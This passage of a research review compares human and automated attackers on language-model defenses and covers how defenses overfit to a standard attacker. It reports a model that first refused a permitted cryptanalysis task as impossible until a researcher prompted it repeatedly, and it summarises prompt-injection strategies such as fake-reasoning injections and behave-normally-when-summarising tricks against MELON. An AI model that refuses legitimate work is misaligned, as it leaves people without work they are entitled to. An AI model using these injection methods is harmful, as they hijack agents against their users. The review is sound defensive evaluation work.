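2. Find the shortest vectors in this lattice. $V$ is always one of them, because $B$ has determinant 1. An algorithm by the cryptographer Léo Ducas can do this by solving a series of smaller problems, none with more than $n/2 + 1$ dimensions.
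3. Use $V$ to construct the symmetry that van Gent and Pulles needed, and apply their method to recover a working key.

The computation needed grows exponentially with the dimension of the hardest problem the attacker must solve. For the version with $n = 512$, that dimension falls from 452 to 257, and the estimated number of basic operations needed to recover a key falls from $2^{150}$ to at most $2^{108}$, which is still far too many to carry out. But HAWK's designers had also published a weakened version as a challenge, and the attack recovered its keys within a few hours on one server.

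#### Was this an insight?

The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), writes that the attack "does not invent fundamentally new mathematics" and extends well-known tools. Steps 2 and 3 support that view, since both rely on published algorithms, but the choice of $\tau$ was new. According to Straznickas and Weis, earlier attacks on this type of problem had used only complex conjugation, which gives a larger lattice under the same construction. The US standards agency had noted that those techniques did not appear to apply to HAWK.

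The model therefore identified a change that made a known line of attack work on a scheme that had resisted it. When Tramèr's team did the same for image classifiers, it counted as expert insight, even though they too were mostly combining known tools. The step was not obvious to specialists either, since HAWK's designers included Ducas and Pulles, who had each helped develop one of the two borrowed algorithms.

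#### What the researchers contributed

The person who ran the HAWK project had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. Anthropic describes the human input as mostly project management, such as advice on how to track ideas and which software to use to check results. Straznickas and Weis describe their role as mainly "directing, organizing and verifying AI work". Several copies of the model worked on the problem together. One rejected the key idea as infeasible, and another found a way to make it work. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

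In a second project, the same model improved an attack on a weakened form of the encryption standard AES, but people seem to have supplied more of the persistence. At first the model treated improvement as impossible and wouldn't work on the problem. A researcher told it that models tend to give up on such tasks and need prompting, and later sent three messages telling it to stop looking for easy results and not to switch to a different cipher. After three more days it found a new technique that made the attack 200 to 800 times faster. None of those messages contained a mathematical idea, but without them the model would have reported that there was nothing to find. An agent that gives up like this when attacking an adversarial defense would make a weak defense look strong.

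The HAWK result is a single success, published by the company that makes the model, so it is weak evidence of how often such an attempt would work. HAWK also suited an agent better than most adversarial defenses would, because the scheme has an exact mathematical specification and a recent paper had explained what kind of discovery would weaken it. A research defense usually comes with neither, and its behavior may depend on details that appear only in the code. However, Mythos Preview is a stronger model than Claude Opus 4.6, which produced most of the recombined attacks in *Claudini* and ran AutoRISE, so part of the difference in originality may come from the models.

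## Do people still find attacks that automated attackers miss?

A person can attack a language model by hand, typing a jailbreak or a prompt injection, reading the answer and trying again. Nasr and colleagues argue that experts working this way routinely outperform the algorithms researchers have built to attack language models. They contrast this with image defenses, which simple algorithms broke far more effectively than any person could.

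People still find attacks that automated attackers miss, partly because text is hard to search. GCG makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, to find a suffix of only 20 tokens. A small change in wording can also shift a model's behavior unpredictably, which makes gradients a poor guide. In a study of twelve defenses published at USENIX Security 2026, Nasr and colleagues could compare people with automated attackers directly, because they ran both automated attacks and a contest with more than 500 participants.

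### The twelve defenses

The defenses belong to four families. Three add instructions to the model's prompt, and three train the model on known attacks. Four use a separate filter to screen the model's inputs or outputs. The last two rely on a secret the attacker supposedly doesn't know.

Every attack in the study repeats the same loop:

1. Propose candidate attacks.
2. Score each one by how the defended model responds.
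3. Select the most promising.
4. Update the candidates, or whatever produces them, and start again.

GCG does this with gradients, but Nasr and colleagues found gradient attacks unreliable on text and used GCG against only one defense. In their two main automated attacks, a language model proposes the candidates. The reinforcement-learning attack uses a model without safety training, which writes a candidate, receives the output and the score, and revises its text over five rounds. It repeats this five-round process 32 times for each test case, and training then makes the more successful kinds of attack more likely. The search attack, which involves no training, keeps a pool of candidates. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes new versions of the promising ones, and another model grades the results from 1 to 10. People in the contest followed the same loop, typing their attempts into a text box.

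| Family | Defense | Automated attack | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Added instructions | Spotlighting | Search | over 95% |
| Added instructions | Prompt Sandwiching | Search | over 95% |
| Added instructions | RPO | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Training on known attacks | StruQ | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
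| Training on known attacks | Meta-SecAlign | Search | 96% |
| Filter | Protect AI | Search | 90% |
| Filter | PromptGuard | Search | 94% |
| Filter | Model Armor | Search | 90% |
| Filter | PIGuard | Search | 71% |
| Secret | Data Sentinel | Reinforcement learning | over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| Secret | MELON | Search | 95% |

Meta-SecAlign's builders, for example, had reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents that use tools, but the search succeeded 96% of the time. The optimizers in *Claudini* later broke Meta-SecAlign too. Training on known attacks gave no more protection than the other approaches.

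These figures depend heavily on the model behind the defense. The results for the four filters come from tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro. With GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded 47% of the time against Spotlighting and 49% against PIGuard. It succeeded only 75% of the time against GPT-5 Mini with no added defense, so some of the resistance came from the model itself. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would raise these rates, but they didn't test this.

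### How much did the experts decide?

For each defense, Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work. They also wrote different scoring rules for the reinforcement-learning attacks. Data Sentinel, for example, prompts a second model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats the text as an attack if that model fails to repeat the key. Someone who understood this defense had to write a rule that rewarded text for redirecting the main model while still letting the second model repeat the key.

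The researchers also checked every successful attack by hand. These checks were warranted because the attacker working on StruQ learned to raise its score by repeating a string many times, which revealed nothing about the defense.

They made fewer such decisions for the eight defenses they attacked by search. They used one algorithm for all eight and did not tune its settings. When they attacked a filter, they passed its confidence score back to the search, but the language model generated the attacks.

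Against MELON, the attacking model also came up with an idea specific to the defense. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a request to summarize the data that the agent's tools returned. If the agent tries to take the same action in both runs, the data probably contains an injection. The search succeeded 76% of the time on Llama-3.3-70B without using any information about how MELON works, because it happened to find text that triggered the action only in the first run. The researchers then gave the attacking model full knowledge of MELON's paper and code. It quickly began writing injections that told the agent to behave normally if it was only summarizing, and the success rate rose to 95%.

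That insight is specific to the defense, and no person had to supply it. It was probably easy to find, because anyone who reads a description of MELON can see that an attack has to behave differently in the two runs.

### A contest on the same scenarios

The contest offered $20,000 in prizes. In each challenge, an agent was doing a task for its user, and participants tried to make it take a specific harmful action. They wrote text that would reach the agent through one of its tools, then watched its reasoning and actions. They weren't told which model they were attacking or whether it had a defense. Every challenge was beaten by at least one participant.

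Twenty-nine scenarios appeared in both the contest and the search experiments:

| Attacker | Scenarios broken |
| --- | --- |
| All participants, counted as one team | 100% |
| Best individual who tried all 29 | 75% |
| One run of the search, with up to 800 queries | 69% |

So people broke about nine scenarios that the search did not. However, the top row counts a scenario as broken if anyone succeeded, and up to several hundred people tried each one, while the search had one run per scenario. The search's results vary a good deal between runs, and Nasr and colleagues expect several independent runs to do better.

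The individual results are much closer. The best participant beat the search by about two scenarios. Only three people tried all 29, and the search beat the other two. The program had to put equal effort into every scenario, and the three people did not have to. The comparison is good evidence that a crowd finds attacks that a single run misses, but it doesn't show that a skilled person beats a program.

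People needed fewer queries overall than the automated search. The best participant used as few as 50, although the search rarely improved after its first 100 to 200 queries.

The share of contest attempts that succeed is a poor measure of a defense, because it also depends on who is attacking. On one challenge, 28.8% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded without a defense, and 43.7% succeeded with Spotlighting. Participants ranged from experts to people who submitted the same thing over and over, so the higher rate could reflect a different mix of participants rather than a weaker model.

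### Professional testers in 2024

An earlier study, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), found a much larger human lead. Experienced testers from Scale AI attacked four defenses, using 240 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. The researchers also ran six automated attacks on three of the defenses and counted a request as broken if any of the six succeeded.

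| Defense | Human testers | Six automated attacks combined |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% |

The people and the programs attacked under different conditions. People could hold a conversation with the model and lead it gradually toward a harmful answer, while each automated attack had to succeed with a single message. Li and colleagues left out the closest automated equivalent, a multi-turn attack called Crescendo, because its code was not yet public. They ran the other programs on default settings. Up to three people worked on each request, each for at most 30 minutes, and most had tested at least three leading models before those models were released. The programs had one advantage, since two of the six could use the model's internals. The researchers urge caution in comparing the success rates.

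Later work on one of these defenses, RR, suggests that automated attacks looked far worse than people in 2024 in large part because nobody had adapted them to the defense or given them enough computing power. Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning to break Circuit Breakers, which is built on RR, 100% of the time on HarmBench, and their attack did not need a conversation.

### When people use scripts

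*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite on Crucible, a website where people try to break language-model systems as a game. The study covered 1,674 users and 30 challenges over 400 days. Users eventually solved a challenge 69.5% of the time when they automated at least some of their attempts at it, compared with 47.6% when they worked only by hand.

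The automated and manual sessions differed in effort and possibly in skill. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones averaged 8, partly because the researchers labeled any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated and any with 10 or fewer as manual. Users also chose whether to automate, and those who could write a script may have been better attackers to begin with. Mulla and colleagues point out that people had little reason to write a script for a challenge they could solve in minutes. This also helps explain why successful manual attempts were faster, with a median of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 for automated ones.

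The study compared people who used scripts with people who didn't. In more than half of the cases counted as automated, the user had also worked on the same challenge by hand. The results still show how much persistence can matter. In one session, a script tried 613 variations on a database request without success. The 614th, which misspelled the name of a hidden table, got the model to reveal the table's contents. Few people would have made that many attempts by hand. On another challenge, someone got a secret out of a model in 12 attempts by presenting the request as a riddle.

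### A larger contest, and GPT-Red

In late 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran a bigger contest on prompt injection with several AI developers and government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. An attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, gave the user no sign of it in its final reply. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

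A few skilled participants contributed a disproportionate share of the successes. One person wrote all 63 attacks in the group that succeeded in the most scenarios, 21 of 41, by telling the agent that it was inside a simulation. Successes kept coming at a roughly steady rate, so participants had not run out of attacks when the contest ended. Dziemian and colleagues did not run an automated attacker for comparison.

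OpenAI later did, on its own copy of the scenarios. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of the same name that OpenAI trained to attack other models. GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and trained against a varied group of defending models. It earned a reward when an attack worked, and the defenders earned one for resisting and finishing their task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. The training used about as much computing power as OpenAI's largest training runs of this type.

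The target in the comparison with people was GPT-5.1. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), a post announcing the work, GPT-Red succeeded on 84% of scenarios and people on 13%. Neither GPT-Red nor the people had practiced on these scenarios beforehand, but the comparison was unequal in other ways:

- GPT-5.1 joined the contest only for its second wave, and people made fewer attempts against it than against any other model.
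- GPT-Red had trained extensively against related OpenAI models.
- GPT-Red's testing tool could return the target's full record of actions, the probabilities of its tokens and feedback from other models. Contest participants saw the agent's response.

The meaning of the 13% is also unclear. OpenAI's post describes it as a share of scenarios, but Wallace and colleagues describe the results as average success rates. In the original contest, at least one person broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 35% of scenarios, the lowest share for any model, so people as a group must have broken GPT-5.1 in at least 35% of the scenarios they tried. The 13% is therefore probably the success rate of a typical human attack, not the share of scenarios that at least one person broke. Nasr and colleagues counted people as a team, which is why their human figure was 100%. Counting people that way here would raise the human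 score against GPT-5.1 and shrink GPT-Red's lead.

Even so, the result is a large change from 2025. GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model with no special training as an attacker, did about as well as people when it wrote a single attack without testing it. It did considerably better when it could try attacks on the target first, and GPT-Red did better still. Automated attackers can therefore now match or beat a typical contest entry.

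GPT-Red and the contest participants also found some of the same strategies. One of GPT-Red's most effective attacks imitates the target's reasoning, so that the target treats the planted instructions as its own thoughts. Dziemian and colleagues found the same strategy in 13,878 human attacks, where it had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies they identified.

### Why developers still pay people

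Researchers and companies have kept hiring human attackers since these results. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (September 2026) tested a defense that turns untrusted text into an image before the model reads it, because models are less likely to follow instructions in images. They attacked it with reinforcement learning and an agent that searched for attacks, and also paid seven experts about $20,000 for 144 hours of work. They pooled the attacks from all three sources to estimate the worst case. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the defense reduced the attack success rate against GPT-5.4 mini from 83.3% to 31.0%.

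Gray Swan has repeated its contest several times, most recently in August 2026. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-week public bounty for prompt injections that the company is sponsoring with other AI developers. OpenAI plans to keep using human testers alongside GPT-Red.

This is sensible because none of the comparisons shows that automated attackers now find everything people can. No later work has overturned the 2025 finding that a crowd breaks scenarios that a single automated run misses. But the broader claim that people are better than programs at attacking language models is now doubtful, at least when someone else has chosen the scenario and the goal. No fair test of the two appears to have been published. Such a test would give both sides the same current model, the same information and a comparable budget, and count the attacks that only one side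 found.

The results for GPT-5.6 don't fill this gap. After OpenAI trained that model on GPT-Red's attacks, GPT-Red succeeded less than 4% of the time on the contest scenarios. When Wallace and colleagues replayed the human attacks from 2025, none succeeded. But people wrote those attacks for older models and couldn't adapt them to GPT-5.6, so the replay can't show what they would find if they attacked it today.

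People may also keep an advantage in deciding what to attack. In all of these comparisons, the organizers had already chosen the harmful goal and, in the prompt-injection tests, where the attacker's text would appear. Wallace and colleagues caution that their result doesn't show that GPT-Red is better than people in general, because people may think of scenarios or types of attack that it misses.

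## Will defenses overfit to the standard attacker?

If most researchers test defenses with the same automated attacker, builders have a reason to design for that attacker. A defense overfits when it does well against one known attacker but not against others that the threat model allows. This can happen without anyone cheating:

- Builders train the defense on the attacker's outputs, and it learns to recognize whatever those outputs have in common.
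- Builders try many versions of the defense and keep the one with the best score.
- Builders choose a design for other reasons, and it happens to stop the attacker from working.

### Choosing the best of fifty versions

Suppose a team trains fifty versions of a defense, each with a true robust accuracy of 30%. The standard attacker misses some adversarial examples, so it overrates each version by a random amount between 0 and 20 points. The average version appears to reach 40%. But the team publishes the version with the highest score, and the largest of $n$ such random amounts is on average

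$$20 \times \frac{n}{n+1}$$

With fifty versions this comes to 19.6 points, so the published defense will appear to reach about 49.6% on average. Even with five versions, it would appear to reach 46.7%.

Choosing the version with the top score also hides real progress. If one of the fifty versions had a true robust accuracy of 35%, it would get the top score only about 27% of the time. The rest of the time, the team would publish a weaker version that scored higher.

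The example assumes that the attacker's errors on different versions are unrelated. If the attacker overrated every version by the same 10 points, choosing the best one would not inflate the score any further. Versions of one defense usually share some flaws, so the real effect is probably smaller than in the example. But a leaderboard can have the same effect even if each team submits only one defense, because the defenses that the attacker overrates most move up the ranking.

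### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation, an early defense for image classifiers, stopped an attack by accident. Its builders trained one network, recorded the probabilities it gave for each training image, and trained a second network to reproduce them. During training, they divided the logits by a constant $T$ before turning them into probabilities. They removed this division when they deployed the second network.

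With $T = 100$, an earlier attack by Nicolas Papernot, one of the defense's builders, could turn a handwritten digit into a chosen wrong digit only 0.45% of the time. Carlini and Wagner (2016) explained why in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. The network had compensated for the division by learning much larger logits, whose absolute values added up to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 in an ordinary network. Papernot's attack chose pixels by their effect on the logits and weighted every change equally, even in a class whose probability was practically zero. The larger logits made this existing weakness far worse.

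Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by $T$ again, used the gradient of the final probabilities and simplified the rule for choosing pixels. Their attack succeeded on 96.4% of images against the distilled network and 86% against an ordinary one, so distillation had added no security. They warned that an attack may fail merely for "superficial reasons". AutoAttack would be less likely to fail in this particular way, because one of its losses ignores the scale of the logits.

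### Training against one attack

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, trained a language model against GCG, the gradient-based search for jailbreak suffixes. They called the method Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2). GCG needed about 20 minutes to find one suffix, which was too slow to repeat throughout training. So they kept a pool of 180 harmful requests with suffixes attached and went on improving the suffixes as the model changed. Each training step worked as follows:

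1. Draw eight requests from the pool.
2. Run five steps of GCG on each suffix, against the current model.
3. Adjust the model so that it is less likely to give the harmful answer and more likely to refuse.
4. Train it on ordinary conversations as well, so that it stays useful.

After 500 steps, GCG succeeded 5.9% of the time against the trained model, compared with 31.8% against the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, one of the most resistant models then available. The training also lowered the success rate of every other attack in the study. But it helped less against attacks unlike GCG. TAP, in which a language model writes and refines the jailbreak, still succeeded 61% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues suggested that builders might need to train against several different attacks.

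In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2025), Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion then broke R2D2 on all 50 of their test requests. They first combined their standard prompt with random search, which changes a few tokens of a suffix at a time and keeps any change that makes the model more likely to comply. This succeeded only 12% of the time. They reasoned that R2D2 had learned to refuse one arrangement, a request followed by a suffix, so they switched to a prompt that gives the model an example to imitate. The new prompt succeeded 90% of the time by itself and 100% with random search.

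Unlike GCG, random search uses no gradients, yet it did badly against R2D2 until the researchers changed the form of the prompt. R2D2 had apparently learned to resist a type of input, regardless of which algorithm produced it.

Training against one attack worked much better for image classifiers. Mądry's network, trained against PGD, lost only three points when Croce and Hein tested it with AutoAttack. This is probably because PGD covers more of its threat model than GCG does. PGD can reach any image within the cap on pixel changes, and other attacks search the same small region. People can phrase a harmful request in countless ways, but GCG changes only the suffix.

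OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, so the model's resistance to GPT-Red could reflect general robustness, overfitting to GPT-Red, or some of each. Only new attacks from a different source could show which.

Attacks on images can also leave traces that a defense could learn to detect. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that even simple detectors recognize AutoAttack's images almost perfectly at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. The paper concludes that AutoAttack makes unrealistically strong changes. But a defense with such a detector would also score very well against AutoAttack, and that score would be little evidence of robustness.

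### Eight defenses against prompt injection

Some builders design a defense around a known weakness of the standard attack. For example, GCG's suffixes usually look like gibberish, so a perplexity filter rejects any text to which a language model assigns very low probability. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested this filter and seven other defenses against prompt injection on 100 cases.

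The filter caught 65% of GCG's strings. Zhan and colleagues then replaced GCG with AutoDAN, a related method that builds the string one token at a time and favors readable text, and the filter caught about 1%. Another defense paraphrases incoming text to break up optimized strings. Zhan and colleagues attacked it with two optimized strings, one to control the agent and another to make the paraphraser leave the first intact. The table compares these attacks with ordinary GCG strings, which they had optimized against an agent with no defense.

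| Defense | Agent's model | Ordinary GCG | Adaptive attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity filter | Vicuna-7B | 24% | 76% |
| Perplexity filter | Llama-3-8B | 22% | 61% |
| Paraphrasing | Vicuna-7B | 53% | 79% |
| Paraphrasing | Llama-3-8B | 8% | 54% |

Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against each of the eight defenses. Most required only a modest change to the standard attack. Against a detector trained to recognize injections, the adaptive attack included a second objective that rewarded strings the detector classified as harmless. The detection rate fell from 61% to 1% with one agent and to 10% with the other.

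Zhan and colleagues also tried each set of strings on the other defenses. Strings usually worked best against the defense they had been optimized for, so a fixed collection of them would make a poor standard test. Zhan and colleagues did not test combinations of defenses, and their attacks needed full access to two small models. But Nasr and colleagues later broke similar defenses on much larger models.

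### Attackers that stop after one message

A standard attacker also has a budget, and a defense may look good only because that budget is small. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured how much this matters on 21 tasks, such as reviewing code or drafting replies to support tickets. A language model attacked for up to 15 rounds and could read the defender's earlier replies. The defender started fresh each round, as if in a new conversation. Three models each played both roles, for 945 battles in total. The table shows the share of battles in which the attacker had succeeded by a given round.

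| Round | Claude Opus 4.6 defending | GPT-5.4 defending | Gemini 2.5 Pro defending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

A developer who tested these models with a single message would find almost nothing to fix. The rates for GPT-5.4 and Gemini were still clearly rising when the battles ended, so 15 rounds is not enough to find every weakness either.

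The attackers did better in later rounds because they learned from the replies, not only because they had more attempts. On three of the tasks, Jain and colleagues gave some attackers the same 15 attempts but hid their earlier attempts and the replies. Those attackers won none of 36 battles, while attackers with the full history won 13.

What they learned was often specific to one defender. When the researchers replayed 62 successful series of attacks, the series worked again on the same model 67.2% of the time, but on a different model only 11.8% of the time. Testing a new model with attacks found against older models could therefore make it look much safer than it is.

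A small experiment also shows that a patch can improve a benchmark's total while leaving a serious weakness in place, which a developer who looked only at the total might miss. The researchers added a paragraph to the defender's instructions, telling it to distrust later additions that contradict the main text. Across six tasks, attackers' wins fell from 110 of 270 battles to 70. On two tasks that involved false claims of authority, wins fell from 23 to zero. On a task where the defender had to protect another user's password, they stayed at 18 of 45.

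These results show how much a developer could overlook by tuning against a short or fixed test. They aren't direct evidence of overfitting, since nobody had tuned these three models against the benchmark.

### RobustBench's corrections

RobustBench, the leaderboard that tests image defenses with AutoAttack, has faced this problem since 2020. An earlier site, RobustML, relied entirely on outside researchers to attack its listed defenses, and they did so too rarely. Croce and colleagues therefore chose a standard attacker but added three safeguards against what they called "overadaptation".

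The leaderboard accepts only networks that have usable gradients, give the same output every time they see the same input, and don't run an optimization on each input. Defenses that break these rules often obstruct attacks without making the network more robust, and no standard attack handles them reliably, so the leaderboard leaves out many of the defenses that most need testing.

RobustBench accepts results from attacks stronger than AutoAttack. Its leaderboard lists both the AutoAttack figure and the lowest robust accuracy anyone has reported, and ranks defenses by the lower one. RobustBench describes AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary.

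The third safeguard applies when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have run. AutoAttack then warns that the result may be unreliable. Croce and colleagues added this rule because of k-Winners-Take-All, a defense whose robust accuracy fell from 18.50% under AutoAttack to 7.40% under Square Attack with 30 restarts.

In April 2026, RobustBench listed 98 defenses for CIFAR-10 at the usual cap, and stronger attacks had lowered the figures for 16 of them. Eleven of these corrections were 0.13 points or less, and one was 0.37. The other four applied to k-Winners-Take-All and three defenses that add a component to an already robust network. The table shows those three, along with a similar entry from RobustBench's list for CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes. MeanSparse suppresses small variations in a network's internal features, and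 the neural ODE moves those features toward a stable state.

| Added component | AutoAttack | Best known attack | Network without the component |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10 | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse on another network, CIFAR-10 | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| Neural ODE, CIFAR-10 | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 44.78% | 42.25% | 42.66% |

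All four defenses appeared to improve on the original network under AutoAttack but were slightly worse than it under stronger attacks, which used known techniques. For MeanSparse, researchers combined Auto-PGD with BPDA. For the neural ODE, they added adversarial examples made for the original network.

The large errors were concentrated near the top of the leaderboard. By AutoAttack score alone, the three CIFAR-10 defenses in the table would have ranked first, third and fifth. Ranking by one attack's score would tend to produce this pattern, because defenses whose robustness the attack overestimates move up. Researchers may also examine the top entries more closely, so some errors lower down could have gone unnoticed. The leaderboard doesn't show whether the builders tuned these components against AutoAttack or happened to choose a design that it evaluates poorly.

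The warning caught only some of these cases. It appears on k-Winners-Take-All and the neural ODE but not on the MeanSparse entries, and the leaderboard lists the warning's status as unknown for about thirty mostly older defenses. Still, AutoAttack's figures have held up well for ordinary adversarially trained networks. The errors matter most to someone who wants to know whether a new component helps, because the claimed improvement is often only a point or two.

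### Would an agent be harder to fit?

A fixed suite makes the same mistakes every time, so people who build defenses can learn to exploit them, deliberately or not. An agent that reads each defense can change its attack when the usual one fails. If this reduced the error in the example above to between 0 and 5 points, the best of fifty versions would appear to reach about 34.9% instead of 49.6%.

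However, agents often fail to get any attack to work. Suppose an agent fails by chance on one weak defense in ten. A team that ran it on fifty weak versions would have a 99.5% chance of finding at least one that survived. Because these failures are random, a few reruns would catch them. A second run would break the surviving version nine times out of ten, and five more runs would almost certainly break it.

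Repeated runs don't help if the agent has a blind spot and fails for the same reason each time. In AutoAdvExBench, for example, an obsolete software library defeated the agents, so any defense built with it would have survived by accident. Jain and colleagues point out that language models may also refuse to write some kinds of attack that a human tester would try. Different companies train their models to refuse similar things, so switching to another company's agent may not help.

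Builders could also exploit such blind spots on purpose, by writing code that is hard for an agent to run or comments that mislead it about how the defense works. An expert might find this suspicious, but an automated test that reported only a final score would not reveal it.

### Remedies and what they cost

A testing organization could keep its attacker secret so that builders couldn't train on its outputs or study its code. But a team could still submit fifty versions, choose the one with the best score, and end up with the inflated 49.6%, so the organization would also have to limit submissions. And outsiders couldn't check a secret attacker for bugs, which even experts' attacks have had.

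Changing the attacker regularly would make it harder for defenses to overfit to it, but old and new scores would not be comparable. To compare them, RobustBench would have to retest nearly a hundred networks for just one of its lists. Croce and colleagues promised to replace AutoAttack if someone produced a consistently better attack that took about as much compute and needed no tuning, but the leaderboard still uses AutoAttack.

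Using several attackers helps only if they fail for different reasons. HarmBench tested models with 18 attack methods, and R2D2 still had the third-lowest average attack success rate. In tests by Jain and colleagues, three attacking models together broke 7, 9 and 12 of the 21 tasks against the three defenders, while Claude Opus 4.6 alone broke 7, 8 and 9. The three together also produced 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone, but that ratio overstates the benefit of variety, because Jain and colleagues counted any difference in wording as a new input and the three models had three times as many battles.

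Some of that difference may also be luck. Opus lost all 15 battles on a task in which the defender plays a merchant in a game, while the other two attackers won 12 of 30. But in a later experiment, Opus won 10 of 15 battles against Gemini on the same task, so a few failed runs don't show that an attacker has a blind spot.

Held-out attacks address the selection problem more directly. The team develops its defense with one set of attackers and runs a separate set only on the final version. In the example with fifty versions, a held-out attacker with the same range of errors would give a result of 40% on average, and the lowest of three such results would average 35%. Adding attackers during development helps less. If the team ranked each version by its lowest result from three attackers, the winner would still appear to reach about 45%.

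Holding out some of the best attacks means builders can't use them to find weaknesses while they can still fix the defense. A held-out attack also becomes less useful with reuse. If a team changes the defense after a bad result and runs the same attack again, it is starting to fit the defense to that attack too.

Organizers can hold out tasks as well as attacks. Jain and colleagues ran a competition in which teams prepared on ten public tasks and were scored on 21 others. All the defenses used the same language model. Attackers succeeded 29.6% of the time against the organizers' basic defense and less often against 19 of the 20 teams' defenses, though two of those were better by only 0.1 percentage points. Among the teams that completed every battle, the best defense held attackers to 8.5%. Much of what the teams learned on the public tasks therefore carried over to the new ones.

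Carlini and Wagner proposed a different safeguard in 2016, advising defense builders to find out why an attack fails and to look for an argument that nobody could adapt it to succeed. This would catch a defense that blocks an attack only by accident, as defensive distillation did, but it takes the kind of expert work that automated attackers are supposed to replace.

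## What does surviving an automated attack prove?

Even a held-out attacker or an expert's attack gives only an upper bound on robustness, which follows from the definition of robust accuracy.

### Why an attack gives an upper bound

An input is safe only if the model answers correctly on every version of it that the threat model permits. Let $\Delta(x)$ be the set of permitted versions, including the original. For a model $f$ and $n$ inputs $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, true robust accuracy is

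$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x') = y_i \text{ for every } x' \in \Delta(x_i)\big]$$

The bracket counts 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and a cap of 8/255 allows up to 17 choices for each, so $\Delta(x)$ can contain about $10^{3780}$ images. An attack $A$ tries perhaps a few thousand of them. An input that is safe against all the permitted versions is also safe against those few thousand, but the reverse need not hold. The measured accuracy $R_A$ therefore can't be lower than $R$. A second attack $B$ adds to the versions tested, so

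$$R \le R_{A \cup B} \le \min(R_A, R_B)$$

Suppose a classifier gets nine of ten images right and two attacks then try to fool it:

| Images | Original | Under attack A | Under attack B | Worst result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 4 | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| 5 | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| 6 and 7 | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| 8 and 9 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
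| 10 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| **Accuracy** | 90% | 50% | 60% | 40% |

Taking the worst result for each image gives 40%, lower than either attack achieved alone. If image 4 has an adversarial example that both attacks missed, the true figure is at most 30%. A third attack might find it, but no further attack can raise the measured figure above 40%.

Croce and colleagues publish an example with RobustBench in which a network classified 46 of 50 images correctly. The first version of Auto-PGD fooled it on 19 of those 46, leaving 54% accuracy, and the second fooled it on one more, leaving 52%. The same network scores 59.53% under AutoAttack on the full test set. The two results are compatible because each is a bound only for the images tested, and with 50 images chance alone can easily shift the result by seven points.

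Upper bounds also can't reliably rank two defenses. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* called a MeanSparse network the most robust on CIFAR-10 because of its AutoAttack score, although RobustBench ranks it just below the network it was built from. RobustBench's ranking isn't settled, since a better attack could lower either network's figure.

### Why a failed attack is hard to interpret

One working example is enough to prove a break, as Athalye and colleagues point out, whereas a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. Anyone can check an adversarial image by measuring how much it was changed and running the defense on it, even if the attacker was lucky or misunderstood the defense. But a failed attack could mean that there was nothing to find, that the search was too weak, or that the code had a bug.

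Athalye and colleagues list several signs that the attack is at fault:

- A one-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- An attack that can't see inside the model does better than one that can.
- Trying 100,000 random changes finds adversarial examples where gradient descent finds none.
- Raising the cap on pixel changes doesn't raise the success rate.

Each sign appears when an attack does worse than it should, usually compared with a weaker attack. If none appears, the attack is at least performing as expected, but a stronger attack may still exist.

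"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" (2018) examined nine defenses, one of which kept 55% accuracy under the paper's attack. The paper found that the principle behind this defense gave no protection at all, but flaws in the implementation made the theoretically best attack fail. The 55% was therefore poor evidence for the principle.

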